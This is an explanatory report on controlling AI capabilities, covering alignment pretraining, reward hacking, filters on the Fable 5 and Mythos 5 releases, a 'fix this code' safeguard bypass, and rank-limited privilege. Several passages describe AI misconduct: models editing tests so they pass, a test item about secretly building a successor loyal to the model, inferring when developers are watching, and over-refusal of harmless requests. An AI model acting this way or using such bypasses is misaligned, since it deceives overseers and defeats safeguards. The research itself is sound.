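In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI changes a model's inclinations. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. The first model's data included the usual amount of text about AI.

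For the second model, the researchers used a list of terms to remove any document that mentioned a leading AI company, a technical term such as "large language model" or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000. They also removed documents that mentioned an intelligent machine together with words such as "kills" or "deceives". This removed 9.3% of the web text, which they replaced by repeating other documents. They wanted to miss as little as possible, so the filter also removed much neutral writing about AI, including a news report on a public discussion of military ethics.

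The other two models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems choosing harmful actions. The other's described AI systems facing similar choices and acting well, often after considering the harmful option and explaining why they rejected it. The documents included news articles, research papers and passages of science fiction.

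The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between a good and a bad action. In one, the model has to design its successor. The model can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from the people who check it. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no matching documents for them.

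The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives results after the researchers trained the models as chat assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. It also includes a fifth model, which combined filtering with good examples.

| Training data | Matched questions | Textbook questions | Matched questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
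| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering reduced bad choices, but adding good examples reduced them much more. After later training, the filtered model was 6 points better than the unfiltered one, while the model with good examples was 25 points better. Doing both was little better than adding good examples alone.

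Part of filtering's apparent benefit may come from how the models handled multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model was the most likely to choose an answer by its position. A model that always did this would score 50%, because the researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders. This tendency therefore pulled the unfiltered model's score towards 50%, regardless of what it had learned about AI.

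The model trained on the bad examples made slightly more bad choices at first, but did better than the unfiltered model after later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, much as Li and colleagues found with text from 4chan. But when the researchers added the bad examples only in a short final stage of pretraining, bad choices rose to 74%, and 43% remained after later training.

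Good examples also worked when the researchers added them only at the end: the model made bad choices 9% of the time after later training. A developer can therefore try this on an existing model without repeating its pretraining. Generating about a billion tokens of synthetic text cost only about $500.

The filtered model provides some evidence for Millidge's claim about lost ability. Its average score on seven tests of general ability was 48%, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model, even though the filter had removed much more than two websites. Adding good examples to unfiltered data lowered the score by 2 to 4 points. The researchers trained each model only once, so these small differences could be due to chance, and none of the tests measured skill at AI research.

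### How much the good examples change

The reduction from 45% to 9% is large, but choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The bad answers were also so obvious that a deceptive model could presumably get a perfect score by avoiding them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose them less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

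The good examples may also have worked partly because they closely resembled the questions. Tice and colleagues tried adding fiction about good AI systems instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it helped much less. They suspect that novels devote too many words to plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes decisions.

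Ordinary later training can also have a large effect. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size, made bad choices 8% of the time with the same instruction. The later training that Tice and colleagues used dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so it wasn't a strong baseline for judging their good examples. The improvement did last through another 728 million tokens of training on multiple-choice questions and programming.

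It offered no reliable protection against harmful training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four main models began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In one case, the model with good examples recommended total censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

When the researchers released their first results, they wrote that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. O'Brien, one of the team, has since called the improvement from filtering modest and said that Anthropic also seems to have found positive examples helpful. Geodesic Research, where several of the team work, says leading AI companies now use this kind of training.

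This fits the earlier evidence, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also reviews, that filtering works better on whole subjects than on tendencies such as toxicity. A model may also pick up a tendency from text that looks harmless. Qureshi's account of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes models that combined clues, each harmless on its own, into a much broader character. A filter that judges one document at a time would miss this.

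Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. For example, detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when they are watching. The researchers suggest that a developer might remove especially harmful material, add good examples, and put other discussion of misbehaving AI in a better context.

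Filtering could also help researchers find out why a model misbehaves. If a model tries to gain power, it may be imitating AI systems described in its training data, or it may have worked out that power is useful for its goals. If a model trained without text about power-seeking AI still tried to gain power, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

### What a filtered model can work out

A capable model might notice that other documents mention websites and papers it has never seen, and infer what they contain, much as GPT-3.5 inferred that City 50337 was Paris. Some critics of the proposal argue that any system able to take over the world could easily think of deception for itself.

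Millidge replied that nobody knows how much a system could infer, and that filtering takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even if it works imperfectly. Filtering might help most with systems that can deceive people but can't reconstruct a whole field of research. Some facts are harder to infer than others. A model can probably guess that its developers test it, but not which questions one company will ask next month. Keeping those questions out of the training data gives some protection even if the model understands testing in general.

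The material to filter also keeps growing. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) warns that without filtering, future models will train on detailed post-mortems of a recent incident involving OpenAI, though it is unclear how much a misaligned model would gain from them.

### Using AI for safety research

A model that knows nothing about alignment is a poor assistant for people working on it. Many researchers hope AI systems will do much of this work, and they already rely on AI for experiments. O'Brien reports "tremendous uplift" from using a fleet of Claude agents around the clock. *Alignment Pretraining* also raises the concern that a filtered model would give governments and the public worse advice about the risks of AI.

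Millidge's answer was to pretrain the model without the sensitive material, test it, and fine-tune it on alignment research only if it seemed safe. The most sensitive information, such as the exact procedures for testing models, would stay hidden even from models trained to help with that research.

This plan would let a company keep information about AI and its training out of its ordinary products while giving a few researchers a better-informed model. But the developer would have tested the model before it learned how to evade the tests, and would have to test it again afterwards, when good results would be less reassuring.

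### Learning from flawed rewards

Developers often train models by rewarding success on tasks, and the rewards can be faulty. For example, a model asked to fix a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. This is called reward hacking. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work in which Anthropic researchers found that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment under realistic training conditions. Standard alignment training improved the model's behaviour in chat, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers used documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character.

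A model that has never read about reward hacking may be less likely to try it. But if it discovers reward hacking anyway, it won't have the context to recognise a faulty test, and may learn a worse lesson from being rewarded. A broad filter would also remove much of what people have written about which AI actions are good or bad.

The evidence for this objection is indirect, because the Anthropic result shows that adding context can help, not that removing it does harm. In the bad-advice experiment by Tice and colleagues, the filtered model was not consistently worse than the others. But that experiment used harmful examples rather than faulty rewards, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

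*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests adding training documents instead of leaving them out. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, which a new word switches on. They aimed to confine any bad behaviour the model picked up in later training to that mode. The method suppresses such behaviour without removing it from the model. Before the paper came out, O'Brien described the team's results as modestly positive but not ready for commercial use.

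### Models that can search the web

A filtered model with a search tool can look up what its developer left out. It could probably also use what it finds, since the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained used biology facts supplied in a prompt.

The restriction may still have some value, because a model has to know enough to look for the material, and its searches leave a record that the operator can check. The operator can also block particular websites or turn off search during tests, though the model could learn from anything a user pastes into a conversation. When a model can search, changing its expectations may work better than keeping it ignorant, since reading one article about a deceptive AI is very different from training on thousands. However, Tice and colleagues did not test models with search tools.

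The invoice reader doesn't need web search, so its operator can withhold it. But an agent that does AI research has to read the papers that Millidge wanted to remove, so its developer needs oversight that works even when the agent knows about it.

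## Withholding abilities from a general model in use

An agent that does AI research needs to know how developers train and monitor models, and a security tester needs help finding flaws in software. Most users need neither, but they often share the same general model because training a separate one for each group would cost too much. So the developer has to decide which of its abilities each user can use.

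Weakening an ability during training weakens it for everybody. A developer can instead leave the ability in the model and control access to it, by sending risky requests to a weaker model or reserving the full model for vetted users. Researchers have also tried switching off part of a model's internal computation for each request. Controlling access leaves the ability in the model's weights, so anyone who stole them would have all of it.

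### Reducing one ability in Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected partners could use it, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. A week later, the company released a less capable model, Opus 4.7, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that during training the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning that it tried to make the model worse at hacking while keeping its other skills, but doesn't explain how.

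The table gives the results of three hacking tests, as reported in Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation. Cybench is a set of security exercises. In CyberGym, the model has to reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a short description. In the Firefox test, it has to turn known crashes in part of the browser into a working attack, with some of the browser's usual defences absent.

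| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, complete attack | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7 was noticeably better than Opus 4.6 at difficult programming but hardly any better at hacking. Hacking skill tends to rise with general ability, so this is the result we would expect if an attempt to reduce that skill had succeeded. Anthropic later said general ability was the likely source of the hacking skill of Claude Opus 5, which it hadn't trained specifically for hacking tasks.

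The evidence is still weak. Cybench had almost no room for improvement, and Opus 4.7 got partway to an attack on Firefox in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.6. The large gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview doesn't measure the reduction either, since Mythos Preview is more capable in general. To measure it, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without the reduction, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

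Anthropic also added filters, partly to test them before releasing a stronger model. According to Mowshowitz, the filters sort security requests into three groups. Opus 4.7 answers the least risky by default, such as those that help many defenders and could do only limited harm. The filters block prohibited requests and risky ones that also have legitimate uses. Security professionals can apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program to have blocks lifted.

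Lifting a block gives professional testers immediate access to whatever the model can do, but it can't restore a skill that training has reduced. A developer who wants one model to serve both the public and these testers therefore has a reason to leave the skill intact and control who can use it.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic withheld abilities from a general model when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with them. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had the relevant filters lifted and was available only to vetted partners who defend important software.

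The cybersecurity filter first checks every conversation with a probe of the model's internal activity. Suspicious conversations go to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. If a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions.

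When a company connects its own software to Fable 5, the service instead blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason, and the company has to arrange for another model to take over. Suppose the invoice reader runs on Fable 5 and an invoice from a laboratory supplier sets off the biology filter by mistake. The company's software would receive a refusal rather than a ledger entry, and the invoice might go unpaid if nobody had planned for this.

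The switch withholds more when the older model is weaker. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 completed an attack in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In CyberGym, they scored 83.8% and 78.1%, respectively. A user whom the filter sends to Opus 4.8 therefore loses most of the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, but much less of the ability to reproduce a flaw that someone has described.

The filter also has to recognise the request. In another test, on attacking the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. By then the model had often worked on the problem for some time. Anthropic trained the filter mostly on long tasks like these, which it believes make widespread abuse possible, so the result is less informative about short requests.

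The biology filters show why a developer might not want to delete an ability altogether. Anthropic asked six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Each was paired with an expert in using language models. With Mythos 5's help, two of the three non-specialist teams produced better and more feasible plans than any specialist team. Six teams are too few for a reliable estimate. But if the model can substitute for rare expertise, it could help both crop scientists and people who want to make a disease worse. Anthropic planned to give vetted biologists access to Mythos 5's full abilities.

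The weights need protection wherever they are kept because they contain the model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that a highly skilled, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. The filters would not help after a theft, but a gap in the model's knowledge left by filtering its training data would still slow the thief down.

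The switch to a weaker model is also mainly a defence against misuse. Restricting what the public can ask does little to stop the stronger model from taking reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, as it sometimes did in tests. Anthropic and its partners also run that model without some of the filters.

### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 also had a limit that users couldn't see. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), described measures to make the model less effective at helping people develop leading language models. They applied to requests on topics such as organising the first stage of training, spreading training across many computers, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic might make the answer worse by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using a lightly retrained version. The company estimated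 that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's stated concern was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers building equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would also stop people who ignored the terms.

Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use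 its best model for its own AI research. He thought the most advanced AI would keep improving and the imbalance of power would grow.

Anthropic apologised the day after the release, telling Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity requests do. The revised system card describes this visible rerouting.

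A hidden limit is harder to evade by rephrasing a request, because people can't easily tell what wording triggers it. But it also hides the filter's mistakes. Someone training a small model to read medical scans might get poor advice, blame their own data, and have no reason to report the error to Anthropic. An outside researcher testing how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development would get a score that was too low.

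Making the limit visible solved these problems but did not answer Howard's objection. If the limit is meant to slow the development of dangerous AI, it can only partly succeed while it exempts a company with one of the strongest models. The exemption makes more sense if Anthropic is right that its safeguards are better than its rivals', a claim that rivals and outside researchers have good reason to want to check.

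### Export controls and "fix this code"

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order used export controls, under which giving a foreign national access counts as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

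The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, traces the dispute to the three-word request in the title. Given such requests, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

#### Why repair and attack overlap

Suppose a programmer gives a model the code for the company's invoice lookup page, which is open to SQL injection, and asks it to repair the page. The model has to find the line where a visitor's text becomes part of a database command. Its repair changes that line, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was. The programmer will also want a test of the repair, and a good test includes the kind of input that would have exploited the flaw.

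An attacker with the same code could make the same request and learn where to attack any website that hadn't installed the repair. A filter could try to find out whether the user owns the code, but much important software is open source, so anyone can download it and many people have a legitimate reason to repair it.

Finding a flaw is easier to separate from building a complete attack, particularly when the software has strong defences. In the Firefox results, for example, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely completed the attack. A developer might therefore be able to allow repairs while blocking the most dangerous later steps of an attack. This offers much less protection for simple flaws such as SQL injection, because an attacker who knows where the flaw is has little left to do.

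#### What the two sides argued

The government cited national security. According to an open letter opposing the controls, signed by about 100 security professionals, the government believed that Fable 5 gave its users a unique "uplift" over other models. The concern is understandable, because Anthropic had considered a model of this class too dangerous for general release two months earlier. If an ordinary request could get past the filters, a more skilful one might reach the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

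Anthropic replied that the bypass had not exposed those abilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an attack. By this account, an attacker would have gained nothing by bypassing Fable 5's filters in this way.

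Anthropic had also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A user could therefore get past a filter without reaching anything dangerous, and the company believed this had happened. It distinguishes such minor bypasses from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a particular dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. It knew of no universal bypass for Fable 5.

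Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She thought the bypass was simple but the behaviour it allowed was too useful to block. Defenders need to ask a model to fix bugs, explain why the fixes matter and write tests for them, and she called this "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She believed nobody could meaningfully fix the problem, and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders.

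An unnamed source told the news site Axios that the administration considered Moussouris a "radical Democrat", and that her involvement as reviewer might have helped to bring about the controls. This is a single anonymous remark, so it is weak evidence of the government's motives.

The comparison with other models is the strongest argument against the controls. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that demonstration from attackers. But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. It doesn't rule out that the same kind of request could lead Fable 5 to a flaw that weaker models would miss, and Fable 5 has the same weights as a model that is better at finding flaws than those weaker models.

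#### How the dispute ended

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the negotiations had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for assessing the security of AI models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also reported, and customers regained access the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reprints a statement in which Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

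Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. Moussouris was right that stopping the technique would make the model less useful for repairing software, though she was wrong if she meant that no filter could stop it.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a bypass by how much ability it adds to what attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could discover the technique. Amazon's finding would probably score low for added ability and high for ease of discovery. An agreed scale might have shortened the dispute, though the government and Anthropic could still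 have disagreed about how much ability the bypass added.

The dispute also exposed a weakness in reserving a model for certain people. Anthropic could vet a few partner organisations, but it had no quick way to sort its millions of ordinary users by nationality. A developer that wants to withhold an ability from some of the public needs to have identified its users before an emergency occurs.

### When the weaker model improves

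Anthropic's newer models still come in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Both match or exceed Mythos 5 at hacking, according to their system card. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra attacked the simulated Zero Energy network when its safeguards were off, which shows how much those safeguards have to block.

The models that take over flagged requests are improving too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, which is less capable than Fable 5 in biology and so less useful to someone with harmful aims. The gap is narrower for some kinds of hacking. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos at finding flaws but exploits far fewer of them. The AI Security Institute judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks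 once inside.

In June, Anthropic's rule was to send flagged requests in its apps to the most recent Opus model. If the same rule applies to cybersecurity, a user who sets off the filter may now get a model close in ability to the one the filter restricted in June, unless Opus 5's own safeguards intervene. Vetted users still have an advantage, because Mythos 5.1 is substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's hacking tests, but the abilities open to the public keep rising.

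A developer who wants a fixed limit would have to keep sending dangerous requests to an old model or refuse them. Both options become less attractive as other companies release stronger models that anyone can use.

### Turning down part of a model

Sending a request to an older model is a crude way to withhold one ability, because that model may be worse at everything else the request involves. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose keeping the same model and limiting the calculations it can do for each request. They call this set of allowed calculations the model's privilege. An operator could then grant or withhold an ability much as an operating system grants or denies access to a file.

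The system has three parts. A monitor gathers information about the request, possibly including who sent it. An allocator uses this information to choose a privilege setting, and an enforcer applies the setting inside the model. The allocator is designed to keep the average setting as low as possible while the model still answers a required share of questions correctly.

The researchers wanted the limit to apply before the model produces an answer, because attackers can keep trying when a model only usually refuses. If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting a forbidden answer, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

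$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Someone with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An operator may notice and stop them, but the model has the ability on every attempt.

#### How the setting works

A layer of a language model turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying it by a large table of weights. Rauba and colleagues replace some of these tables with a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how strongly one pattern is present in the incoming numbers, and adds a matching amount of another pattern to the outgoing ones. The table at privilege setting *g* is

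$$W(g)=\sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern that piece *i* measures and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern it adds. At a setting of 56, the layer uses only the first 56 pieces. At 57, it uses the same ones and one more, so each setting includes everything available at the settings below it. Mathematicians call the number of independent pieces in a table its rank, and the setting puts an upper limit on the rank. The operator can raise it again at any time.

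Dropping pieces from an ordinary model ruins its predictions, because its developers trained it to use all its weights together. The researchers therefore fine-tuned their models to work at many settings. At each training step, they measured the model's error at the full setting and at one lower setting chosen at random, then adjusted the weights to reduce both errors.

#### What the models lost

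The researchers tried this on three models with between half a billion and about a billion parameters. One task was to determine whether a string of letters contained a shorter string, as "eabade" contains "aba". The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three accuracy targets between 80% and 95%. This model's full setting was 896.

| How the allocator chose the setting | Accuracy | Average setting |
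|---|---|---|
| Always full | 100% | 896 |
| Always lowest | 78% | 56 |
| One fixed setting, chosen in advance | 93% | 299 |
| Start low, rise in steps while the model is unsure | 90% | 178 |
| Start low, jump to full if the model is unsure | 90% | 353 |

Raising the setting in steps gave 90% accuracy with an average setting of about a fifth of the full one. This uses less privilege because easy questions stay at a low setting, but the model has to process hard questions several times. Jumping straight from a low setting to the full one takes at most two passes but raises the average setting.

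A model can still be capable at a low setting, though. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the other two, got 96 to 98% of answers right on all three tasks at a setting of 128 out of 2,048. Cutting that model's privilege to a sixteenth would have withheld almost none of its ability at these tasks. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that rank is only a rough stand-in for what a model can do.

They also tried to withhold ability in particular subjects. Lowering the setting in a single layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B usually had little effect, but a few layers mattered much more for some subjects than for others. A search program then tried combinations of up to nine reductions, favouring those that lowered scores in the chosen subjects and penalising any that lowered another subject's score by more than one percentage point. This reduced the model's scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, with limited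 damage to subjects such as physics and mathematics.

#### Whether the ability is really out of reach

Another experiment compared this method with telling a model not to answer. Rauba and colleagues gave Pythia-1B strings of brackets and asked whether each opening bracket had a matching closing one, then told it to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. At high settings, a probe could still read the correct answer from the model's internal activity, so the instruction had only hidden it. At settings of 64 or below, the probe did little better than guessing.

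This is good evidence that a low enough setting stops the calculation itself. But the setting was lower than any the allocators used for this model. Their lowest was 128, at which the model still got 87% of the bracket questions right. The researchers also tested brackets rather than the chemistry they had suppressed, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could no longer use the chemistry. They warn that clever prompts or further training may recover suppressed abilities. Anyone who has the weights can choose the full setting.

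The allocators in these experiments would also be unsuitable for safety as they stand. They grant more privilege when the model is unsure of its answer, so a difficult question about weapons would get more than an easy one about the weather. An allocator meant to prevent misuse would have to determine whether a request is dangerous or whether the user is allowed to make it. Fable 5's filters have the same problem. Limiting the model's internal calculations wouldn't make it easier to tell a defender from an attacker who asks for the same repair.

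No such judgement is necessary when a service has only one purpose. The operator of the invoice reader could use one low setting for every request, after testing that the model still reads invoices well at that setting and does badly at chemistry and programming. A smaller model built only for invoices would be safer still if it worked, because it would have no higher setting that an attacker or a careless administrator could restore.

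## Weighing safety against usefulness

Restricting a model that only reads invoices takes away little that its users need. When many people share a model, almost any restriction makes it less useful to some of them, and the developer has to compare their loss with the harm the restriction would prevent.

### What to count

The most obvious drawback is worse performance on the job itself, which the developer can measure by comparing the model with an otherwise identical unrestricted one. The loss was small in the experiments that filtered out weapons knowledge, and results were mixed in those that left out code. The loss is usually larger in subjects closely related to what was removed, and an average over many subjects can hide it. A developer who removes virology should therefore test the model separately on vaccine research.

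Refusing harmless requests makes a system less useful in a way that is separate from lost ability, because the model may still be able to do the work. Testers can collect real requests, ask people to mark the harmless ones, and count how many of those the system refuses. The developer must also pay for staff and computing, including training runs that fail because of a poor filter.

The benefit of restricting a capability is the harm this prevents, which is usually much less than all the harm someone could do with the capability, because other safeguards would have prevented some of that harm anyway. If a criminal gets the same help from another company's model, the restriction has prevented nothing. Testers should therefore compare what people can do with the unrestricted model to what they can do with the best available alternative.

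### A worked decision

Suppose a developer sells access to a general model that can write code. The developer is considering leaving attack methods out of the training data and training the model to refuse requests for them. The figures in this example are invented.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse programming | Users lose 0.2% of $500 million in value | $1 million |
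| Less help for security testers | 5,000 testers lose $400 each | $2 million |
| Harmless requests refused | 2 million refusals at 50 cents each | $1 million |
| Retraining | $6 million, spread over two years of use | $3 million |

The total cost is $7 million a year. The harm avoided is

$$N\times s\times(1-r)\times L$$

where *N* is the number of successful break-ins the unrestricted model would assist each year, *s* is the share of these attackers whom the restriction denies the model's help, *r* is the share of those who would succeed with another system instead, and *L* is the average damage. With 100 break-ins, 60% for both shares and damage of $500,000 each, the restriction prevents 24 break-ins and saves $12 million. It is worth $5 million a year more than it costs.

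The restriction is still worthwhile if any one of the costs doubles. The result depends much more on *r*, the share of attackers who would succeed with another system. The restriction breaks even when *r* is about 77%, and at 90% it saves only $3 million, which is less than it costs. Halving *s* would also turn the gain into a small loss, but the developer can estimate *s* by testing the model, whereas *r* depends on what criminals and other companies do.

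The calculation also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The developer pays for retraining and may lose customers, while most of the savings go to companies that criminals would otherwise have attacked. A developer that considered only its own profits would probably reject this restriction even though it benefits society.

Averages are much less helpful for rare disasters. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, a restriction that lowers its yearly probability by one in 100,000 is worth $100 million a year. If the restriction lowers the probability by one in 10 million, it is worth $1 million a year. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart, so the decision has to rest on rougher considerations, such as how many people need the knowledge for legitimate work and how easily attackers could get it elsewhere.

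### Does limiting abilities cause most of the loss?

Making a model safe can take extra work and computing, and it can reduce the model's performance. Researchers call these burdens the alignment tax, though most measurements of it concern lost performance. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which presents a training method meant to avoid this loss, defines the tax on reasoning as how far the model's reasoning performance falls from its level before safety training. This measures the size of the loss but doesn't identify which part of the training caused it.

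Citing refusals of harmless requests, Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the loss in usefulness comes from capability control and little from teaching a model to follow people's intentions. A commenter on the online essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* similarly argued that training a model on people's preferences for helpful answers, without rewarding harmless ones, would probably improve its abilities.

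Some experimental evidence fits the conjecture. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested two sets of safety examples on models that reason step by step. Training on direct refusals made the models safer than training on SafeChain, a set of examples that include reasoning, but it also reduced reasoning accuracy more. However, this compared two kinds of safety training, so it doesn't show how much alignment without refusals would have reduced accuracy. Short refusals might also weaken reasoning just because they are short, whatever their subject.

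Data filtering is evidence against a broad version of the conjecture, because it is also a form of capability control and the experiments with weapons knowledge found little loss in other capabilities. The loss may depend more on how a developer imposes a limit than on the limit itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that reduces the loss by freezing, during safety training, the parameters most important for reasoning.

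The conjecture is also partly true by definition if every mistaken refusal counts as a drawback of capability control. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a stuck computer process has misunderstood its user, so its mistake could instead count as a failure of alignment.

#### Measuring the overlap

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical account of why some skills suffer more than others. Young pictures a model's internal activity as a point in a space with many dimensions, and assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in another direction improves a particular skill. If the angle between these directions is α, the tax rate for that skill is

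$$\tau=\cos^2\alpha$$

At a right angle the rate is zero, so a developer can make the model safer without affecting the skill. At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25, but the developer can still leave the skill unchanged by moving the point only at right angles to the skill's direction. This achieves √(1 − 0.25), or about 87%, of the possible safety gain.

Because the rate is a square, it is the same whether the safety change would help or harm the skill. A developer therefore also needs to know which way the two directions point. The theory assumes that safety and skills correspond to simple directions. Young doesn't treat the theory's agreement with earlier results as confirmation, since other theories would fit them too. One of those results came from a method that keeps safety changes away from directions used for other skills. The method lowered performance by less than 1% on most tests, with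 exceptions in mathematics and programming.

Young also suggests measuring the tax on each skill in models of increasing size. If the tax shrinks as models grow, the skill and safety overlapped only because the smaller model had too little capacity. If it levels off, the conflict is more fundamental. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes an earlier finding that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost ability in alignment training and larger ones didn't, so results from small models may overstate this loss.

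#### What would test the conjecture

A direct test would train four copies of one base model on equal numbers of examples. The first would learn to follow people's intentions from examples that contain nothing to refuse. The second would learn only to refuse forbidden subjects, the third would learn both, and the fourth would train on neutral text of similar length. The fourth copy would show how much ability a model loses from further training alone.

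The researchers would then test all four on general skills and on harmless questions close to the forbidden subjects, counting refusals separately from wrong answers. If the first copy scored one point lower than the neutral copy on general skills, the second four points lower and the third five, the results would support the conjecture. If the first two lost one point each and the third lost five, most of the loss would come from combining the two aims. Repeating the test with data filtering in place of refusals would show whether the method matters more than the limit.

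If the conjecture is right, developers could recover much of the lost performance by improving how they impose limits. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that spreading the limits over training data, model weights and outside filters should reduce performance less than relying only on the final stages of training.

### When a weaker system is more useful

A restriction can also make a system more useful. *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (Grace, 2026), a post for the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of hiring an accountant. An extremely capable AI system might do the books better than a person, but an employer might still prefer the person if only the person can be trusted to be incapable of hacking the accounts. Likewise, a babysitter might prefer a child who can't pick locks or start fires.

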